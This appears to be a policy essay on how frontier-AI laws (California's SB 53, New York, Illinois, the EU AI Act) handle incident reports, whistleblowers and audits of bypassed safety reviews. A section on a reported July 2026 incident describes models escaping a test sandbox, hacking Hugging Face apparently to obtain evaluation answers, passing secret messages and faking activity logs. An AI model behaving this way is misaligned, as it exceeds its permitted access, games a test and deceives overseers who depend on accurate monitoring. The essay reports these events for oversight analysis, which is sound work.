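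A bipartisan House draft in June would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This might be a good trade for catching bypasses, since an auditor who can see a safety committee's decisions is more useful than a published summary of them. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

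In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech, and the Trump administration's Justice Department moved to join the case, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Colorado's law concerns automated decisions about consumers, so a ruling wouldn't directly affect SB 53. But a developer could make a similar free speech argument against compulsory safety reports.

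The Next Web reported that Congress was still deadlocked at the end of August. EPIC, a privacy group, had contested every federal move toward pre-emption since December 2025. In late November it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As of early December, then, SB 53 remains in force, and large frontier developers must still publish and follow their frameworks.

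## Confidential reports to governments

The three state laws also require confidential reports to officials. Large frontier developers must regularly summarize the risks of using their own models internally, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, which the statutes define narrowly. A company that omits a bypass from its public documents might still have to reveal it in one of these reports, depending on what they must contain.

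| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
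| Summaries of internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the agency accepts |
| First yearly report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

When the reporting clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could investigate for three weeks, say that it discovered the incident only at the end, and then take another 15 days. In New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test.

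If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York still expects the ordinary report within 72 hours.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Transparency reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, but the developer may use the model internally for months before that or never release it at all. The summaries of internal use are the only regular reports from which a state could learn about such a model.

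In California, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording leaves a gap, because the summary doesn't have to cover a model that was never assessed. For example, a company's framework might require the safety committee to assess a model before more than 100 employees use it. If a team gives a new model to 3,000 engineers without asking the committee, the company has broken its framework, but its next summary won't mention the model. Officials who don't know the model exists won't notice the omission.

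A list of every frontier model in internal use, with the date of its last review, would let the office spot the gap, but SB 53 doesn't require one. The law doesn't define "internal use" either. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes this and suggests the phrase may refer to updates or modifications of a model. The ordinary meaning, a company's staff using its own models, seems more likely, because the law also requires developers to plan for models that get around oversight during internal use.

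### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Compromised weights.** Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
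4. **Deception by a model.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Illinois uses the same definitions, and New York's are very similar.

A bypass rarely involves stolen weights. In India, Microsoft ran a model that it had received from OpenAI as a partner. Even if a court treated running it without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance as unauthorized access, nobody is known to have died or been injured. The injury requirement also usually rules out treating a bypass as loss of control. Besides, the model is normally doing what the people responsible for the bypass want.

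A catastrophe means mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If an unreviewed model caused one, the developer would have to report it, but the report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer could provide all of this without mentioning that nobody had reviewed the model.

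Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anybody gets hurt. Murati testified that Altman told her something false about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. No category covers deception by a person, but the state might now be entitled to a report if a model had sent her a false message to get around the company's controls.

### What happens to a report in California

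Suppose a developer found on 2 March 2026 that one of its models had been hiding its activity from the company's monitoring during ordinary work, and judged the risk serious enough to qualify.

1. By 17 March, the developer had to file a report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a secure portal, which members of the public can also use to report incidents.
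2. The Office of Emergency Services had to review it. For reports from the public, review is optional.
3. The office or the attorney general could then send it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they had to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.
4. A journalist who requested the report would not get it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act. Even legislators may receive a version with the trade secrets removed, CalMatters (2025) reported.
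5. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor. It would include the incident in anonymized and aggregated form.

The reporting process does not include sending the report to the developer's own safety committee. A company lawyer could file it on time while the committee, unaware of it, considers whether to approve the next version of the same model. The Office of Emergency Services has no duty to tell the committee, and the report does not have to state whether the committee had approved the model in the first place.

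A developer can fix this itself. Its framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the developer could use it to promise the committee a copy of each report on the day of filing. The law would then require the company to keep that promise.

There are good reasons to keep the reports from the public. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and companies will probably write more frankly if competitors can't read the reports. Neither reason applies to the directors or reviewers responsible for safety inside the company.

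The yearly report may not reveal much. Few companies train models above the law's computing threshold, so a detailed description could identify an unnamed developer, and the office will have to be vague. If the report shows no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none or companies failed to report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

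### The July 2026 escape

The largest test of the incident rule so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the hacking evaluation.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and made the breach public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own network. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the next day it notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part in the breach. Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

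A team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of these warning signs, and the tests resumed. The information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, much as news of the India test did not reach OpenAI's directors through the normal channels.

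OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that it was regularly briefing its own oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee, on the new controls and their effects. SB 53's reporting rules did not require those briefings, and a company with a weaker committee could have left that committee out.

### Why no report was due

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local also quotes the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

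Most of the definition clearly didn't apply. The parts covering compromised weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none was known. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

It is less clear whether the law covers deception by a model. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that independent investigators found the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Nobody had asked them to deceive OpenAI, so one could argue that the exclusion did not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

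The behavior would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and an official could reasonably decide that stealing test answers does not. The state's reading is defensible, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", which supports the opposite reading.

The developer is the first to judge whether an event is reportable, and it does not have to tell anyone if it decides that the event isn't. A legal department's opinion that a model needs no review has the same weakness. The law could require the developer to record these decisions and give the state a list of them, much as the EU's original rules required providers to register systems they had classified as not high-risk.

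A reporting deadline would have made little difference to when the Hugging Face breach was disclosed. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August, and OpenAI went public before either date. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI did. A legal duty to report is useful for the incidents that companies don't choose to disclose. Mission Local writes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to another, previously undisclosed incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

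At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to check while the reports are confidential and nobody outside the companies knows how many there should be.

### Proposals to widen the rule

On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The Next Web called it the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

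The definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, and because it includes the word "could", it would apply even if nobody had been injured. But the request, as reported, is for monitoring. Unless legislators also added these events to the list of reportable incidents, a company could detect one and tell no one. The definition would also exclude an escape that stayed within the developer's own network.

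The request can be read as self-interested. About a year earlier, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI had argued against duplicative state rules for smaller developers and warned that California could fall behind. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, who said that expensive monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer rivals, but that the protections might still be necessary.

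The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. If the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, most startups would never face them. If they applied to all frontier developers, as incident reporting does now, smaller companies would bear costs that OpenAI has already absorbed. OpenAI also had the simpler motive of looking responsible a month after its models had hacked another company. None of this makes the proposal bad, but it is a reason to look closely at what it leaves out.

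Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended the law in July, telling KQED that it was meaningful but that the work wasn't done because AI keeps changing. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. That is plausible, because SB 1047 defined safety incidents to include a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured.

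Wiener also joined other lawmakers on 3 September in calling for frontier companies to slow down, without asking for a full pause. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported that he won election to Congress in November, so he will no longer be in the state Senate when California amends his law.

A federal proposal has the same gap as SB 53. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Its thresholds are lower than California's, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the breach that the bill's sponsors cited as an example might not have been reportable. The draft was dated 13 July,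 before the breach became public.

Wider definitions would bring in more reports that someone would have to sort. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues say that how to triage incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

None of these proposals covers a bypass, because they all define an incident by what a model does or what harm follows. Legislators could add a fifth kind of incident, in which a developer releases a frontier model, or uses it extensively inside the company, without a review that its own framework requires. The developer would have to report it within days of discovering it, even if the model had caused no trouble.

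Companies may be reluctant to report bypasses, because skipping a promised review already breaks SB 53 and a report would give the attorney general grounds for a case. A lower penalty for prompt reports would help, and some bypasses, like Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2, are accidents that a company has no strong reason to hide. Deliberate bypasses would probably still go unreported, but concealing them would be a second violation, and employees who knew about them could cite a clear rule.

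### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU collects more information, and earlier. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, or after it learns that the model will. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, should therefore know that a powerful model exists before anyone releases it.

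The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim report first. The AI Office receives the text without redactions, unless national security laws require them. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input.

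That description matters most for a safety veto. A company that had skipped its committee would have to either describe a decision made without the committee or mislead a regulator. Signatories also send the AI Office their safety frameworks, so an official could compare the promised procedure with the one described. But the company writes both documents, and the AI Office would need to use its inspection powers to see the approval itself.

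The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. They run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

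The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that.

A cyberattack by a model fits this list much better than it fits California's. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face breach. It is less certain that OpenAI had to report it, because a research model that it never put on the market was mainly responsible, and the AI Act excludes research and testing before that point. The case for a report is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, because OpenAI says agents running it copied private data from Hugging Face during the incident.

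The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the July breach. It can now fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

A skipped review is not a serious incident under the Code either, so the model report is more likely to reveal one. That report is due when a company first offers a model on the EU market. If Microsoft ran its trial today and only users in India could reach the model, the trial alone would not require a model report.

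## Whistleblower channels that reach the safety committee

All the rules so far depend on a company logging, listing or reporting what it does, and a company that has bypassed its safety committee may do none of these. Its employees will often know anyway, because launching a model or setting up a partner's trial takes many people, and some of them will notice that the committee hasn't approved it. OpenAI's directors heard about Microsoft's test in India because an employee mentioned it after a board meeting.

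### How often tips expose wrongdoing

Nobody seems to have collected figures on how bypassed safety reviews are discovered, but such figures exist for corporate fraud, which insiders also hide from the people meant to check them.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about the largest fraud by an insider that each has recently investigated. Its 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. About half of the tips came from employees. The sample isn't random, and it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

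*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In health care, where employees who reveal fraud against the government can often sue on its behalf and keep part of the money, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. The employees' share may be lower than in the examiners' cases because these were public scandals at big companies.

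In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees had made through one large hotline provider. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a 2018 article for Harvard Business Review, Welch and Stubben put the difference at 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years, for each standard deviation (a typical gap between companies) in the number of reports. Hotlines may not explain all of this difference, because a well-run company probably gets more reports and also does less wrong.

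Tips about a bypass may be rarer than tips about fraud. Fraud is a crime, and it usually leaves discrepancies in the accounts. Employees who see a launch without a review may assume that the committee approved it and that nobody told them. Staff would find it easier to report a bypass if they could look up the committee's approvals.

### What a channel needs

A useful channel protects the sender, avoids the managers who arranged the bypass, reaches someone who can investigate, and replies to the sender. Avoiding those managers can be difficult. According to Murati, the chief executive made the false statement about GPT-4 Turbo, so a hotline that reported to him would have been useless. Without a reply, the sender can't tell whether the company dismissed the report or lost it, and so can't judge whether to go to a regulator.

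SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, and it deals with each of these needs to some extent.

### Who can report what in California

The chapter's strongest protections are for covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the scope of this definition is still unclear. Because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. It probably also excludes many of the people best placed to see a bypass, such as product managers and staff who work with partners.

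A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, but the belief doesn't have to be correct.

The second ground is much easier to use for reporting a bypass. Releasing a model without an approval that the developer's safety framework promised violates SB 53, so the employee need not show that the model is dangerous. If the framework contains no such promise, the employee usually has to use the first ground, which requires reason to think that the model could cause a catastrophe, even though the review meant to assess that risk was skipped.

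The law protects reports to four kinds of recipient:

- the attorney general, including through the state's whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't name safety committees. An employee who sits on a review board probably qualifies as a covered employee with authority to investigate. An outside director is not an employee, but a director of the sender's own company seems likely to count as a person with authority over the sender. A partner's representative on a joint board fits neither description. If an OpenAI employee told one of Microsoft's members of the Deployment Safety Board about a bypass, SB 53 might not protect that employee.

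Journalists aren't on the list either, so SB 53 would not have protected Kokotajlo when he spoke to the New York Times. The Institute for Law & AI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

Other staff are still protected by section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. It covers employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. They can report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it.

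SB 53 made this older law more useful. Any employee of a large frontier developer can now use it to report that the company skipped an approval its framework promised, because skipping it is illegal. But the older law doesn't protect warnings about dangers that are legal, and it excludes contractors. Both laws cover only people whose employment falls under California law. Microsoft is based in Washington State and ran its test in India, so many of the people who knew about that test probably wouldn't have been covered.

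### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that report.

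Suppose a developer's framework requires the safety committee's approval before anyone outside the company uses a model. On 4 February, an evaluator at the developer discovers that a partner's customers are already using a model the committee has never seen.

1. The evaluator files an anonymous report the same day, naming the vice president who arranged the trial.
2. By 4 March, the company must tell the evaluator how far its investigation has got. If the answer is unconvincing, the evaluator can go to the attorney general.
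3. On 31 March, the company sends its quarterly report to the officers and directors, but may leave out the vice president if that person is an officer.
4. By 4 April, the evaluator gets a second update.

The directors learn of the trial after eight weeks, but it could take much longer. A company could report to its directors on 1 January and 30 June and still have reported once in each quarter. A whistleblower report filed on 2 January might then not reach the directors for almost six months, long enough for a partner to finish a trial and launch the product.

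The quarterly report reaches the safety committee only if its members are directors or officers, so a review board made up of other staff might never see it. A company could fix this by promising in its framework to send the committee, within days, any whistleblower report about a review. SB 53 removes the company's duty to show a report to the person accused in it but doesn't forbid it, and an executive who controls the process could ask to see everything.

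An anonymous reporter may still be identified, because only a few people may know about a bypass. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify the sender. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. Somebody who files an honest but poorly supported report and is then identified could lose their job and have no claim under SB 53.

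### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing somebody for reporting a problem. Under SB 53, the employee first has to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor, though it needn't be the main reason. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. The Institute for Law & AI says the same shift in the burden of proof applies when other employees sue after reporting a violation of SB 53.

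If the company in the example fired the evaluator three weeks after the report, the timing and a few messages might satisfy the first step. The company would then need more than a plausible explanation for the firing. Poor performance reviews from before the report would help it more than reviews written afterwards.

Two recent disputes involve employees who lost their jobs after raising safety concerns, though the facts in both are contested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In June, a former engineer sued xAI in California, claiming it had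 fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). SB 53 might not help either of them, because concerns about child safety or bias don't usually involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can block a dismissal while the case continues. When deciding whether to block a dismissal, it must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are ambiguous and lack compensatory and punitive damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee could win damages, which seems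 the better reading because SB 53's remedies add to those under other laws.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees with safety responsibilities. The experts Governor Newsom had asked for advice had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, was also disappointed.

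Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that AI companies wanted to protect their trade secrets and not be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers". Senator Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't remember the details of the late changes, but he called the law a bold step because it protected people who reported dangers that broke no law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that legislators narrowed the bill, including its definitions, "to address opposition concerns".

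Gandhi's argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected people who talk to the press, but it protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, and the reports to officials are exempt from public records requests. Letting contractors use the same confidential routes would expose few trade secrets, though companies would have to spend time answering more complaints, some unfounded.

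Employees can report a violation of SB 53 before any harm occurs, and they need only reasonable cause to believe a danger exists. The Public Press also overstates its case when it says that they are protected only once somebody has been hurt, or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. If a company skips a review that its framework promised, the general law still protects employees who report it, so the amendments mostly hurt contractors and other outsiders. The amendments did more damage to early warnings about dangers that involve no violation of the law, because most staff are no longer protected when they give them.

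The post *More on SB 53*, on the blog Out of Control, argues that California already protected whistleblowers well and that SB 53's new provisions have serious side effects. California's general whistleblower law does cover a great deal, but it doesn't protect a safety researcher who thinks a legal release is about to go badly wrong.

### Illinois, New York and the EU

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the Illinois law sets up nearly the same whistleblower scheme as California's. It has the same definition of a covered employee, an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates, and quarterly reports to officers and directors, except those accused. Covered employees can also use the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

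New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final version of its AI law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general law still protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. A researcher in New York therefore has broader protection than one in San Francisco, but the AI law gives them no anonymous channel or right to a monthly response, and it doesn't require the company to tell its directors about reports.

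The EU's AI Act relies on the general whistleblower directive of 2019, which has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2026. The directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through their work. A European appendix to OpenAI's (2026) policy on raising concerns lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members among those protected. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. As in California, the employer must justify its treatment of someone who has reported a breach.

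| | California | Illinois, from 2027 | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Safety staff; other employees if they report a violation of law | Safety staff, under the AI law | Employees and contractors, under the general law | Anyone who learned of the breach through work |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a breach of the AI law | Violations of law and substantial dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
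| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Required | Not required | Each country decides |
| Answer to the sender | Every month | Every month | No rule | Within three months |
| Report to directors | Every quarter | Every quarter | No rule | No rule |

The directive can also protect people who go to the press, for instance if they first reported a breach to the company and the authorities and nobody acted in time. Kokotajlo would have had a better chance of protection under a rule like this if the test had broken a law. The AI Act doesn't require a company to have a safety committee, so an employee would have to argue that skipping the review breached one of the Act's broader duties, such as assessing and limiting systemic risk.

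Congress is considering several bills that would protect AI employees nationwide. The strongest, according to Sayidali and colleagues, is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law, and it has no threshold of 50 victims. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with contractors also covered. Neither had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

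### OpenAI's exit agreements

Legal protection does little for employees who have signed it away. OpenAI's exit agreement, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, barred departing staff from criticizing the company. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that they also had to agree not to tell anyone they had signed. Current employees therefore could not know that former colleagues had agreed to keep quiet.

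OpenAI withdrew the clause after press coverage in May 2024. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organizations (VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalize staff who went to federal regulators and required them to waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

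SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients listed in the law, or from making reports protected by general whistleblower law. Threatening to take away someone's shares for contacting the attorney general would presumably break this rule. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from paying a former employee not to talk to the press.

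Kokotajlo's decision to speak publicly had an effect. Microsoft admitted the India test much earlier than Madhyamam's dating suggests. In August 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial. They credited the reversal to a former employee's report and press scrutiny. Microsoft's denial therefore lasted about two months at most after Kokotajlo spoke.

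### Published policies

OpenAI introduced an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024 and later published its whistleblowing policy. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their policies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said that they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since published its policy. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, still counted four of six major AI companies that had not done so.

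AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the January 2026 version of OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. The policy covers contractors as well as employees and lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" and gaps in launch processes as examples of concerns to raise.

OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies the report. If the report is about misconduct, which includes intentional violations of the company's safety policies, an investigator collects documents and interviews those involved, and the sender should get an update within 30 days. If it is about a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to check whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. The team may then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under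 the policy, this safety review is not a formal investigation.

Asking whether the right people made the decision is a good test for a bypass, but the compliance team answers that question and decides whether the committee hears about the report. Disputed cases are the most likely to stop with the compliance team. If an executive says the lawyers saw no need for a review, the release may not look like an intentional violation. The report could then count as a safety concern, and nobody would have to interview the lawyers.

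According to AIWI's first reading of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, the company treats internal reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected from retaliation. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect such reports, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. AIWI was still trying to establish the legal basis for Anthropic's promise, and until a court tests it, staff are relying largely on the company's word.

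### Warnings that arrived and failed

Months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

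This case is a good test of a channel, although no one has reported that it was a bypass. The employees knew whom to write to and got an answer, but the people who answered were also responsible for meeting the release date. It is unclear from the reports whether the emails reached the Safety and Security Committee.

A Chinese summary of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns about monitoring for months and that OpenAI ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He also said OpenAI needed to improve its safety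 practices faster and had slowed some development work.

The evidence is mainly the two employees' account and the messages the reporters saw. Companies get many warnings that turn out to be wrong, and the ones that precede a disaster are easy to pick out afterwards. But a specific complaint about missing monitoring is easy to check, and the executives reportedly responded by talking about the schedule, not whether the complaint was true.

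Under SB 53, the two employees could have used the anonymous channel if they believed in good faith that the poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk or broke OpenAI's framework. The directors would then have received the warning, perhaps before July, but telling them might not have been enough. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that staff had taken other security complaints to the company's leaders and its board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of them came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

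SB 53 requires a company to tell the person who sent a report what it has done in response, but the company may answer that it has done nothing. A developer could promise more in its framework, for example by requiring the safety committee to record a decision, with reasons, on every report of a missing review or safeguard before the model goes any further.

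## Audit and inspection rights

Whistleblower channels work only if somebody notices a bypass and decides to report it. An auditor can look for bypasses even when nobody has complained, but needs the right to see the company's records and, just as importantly, to choose which ones.

### How an auditor would look for a bypass

Suppose a safety committee's rules require its approval before anyone outside the company uses a model. An auditor would check a year's releases and trials like this:

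1. Get the full list of releases and outside access. The company has to hand it over before it learns which entries the auditor will examine, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen ones.
2. Compare the list with traces that other people created for other reasons, such as invoices, contracts and records of computing use on each account.
3. Draw a sample of entries from the list.
4. Match each one to an approval, using the committee's own copy and not one supplied by the team that launched the model.
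5. Report the results to the committee or the independent directors.

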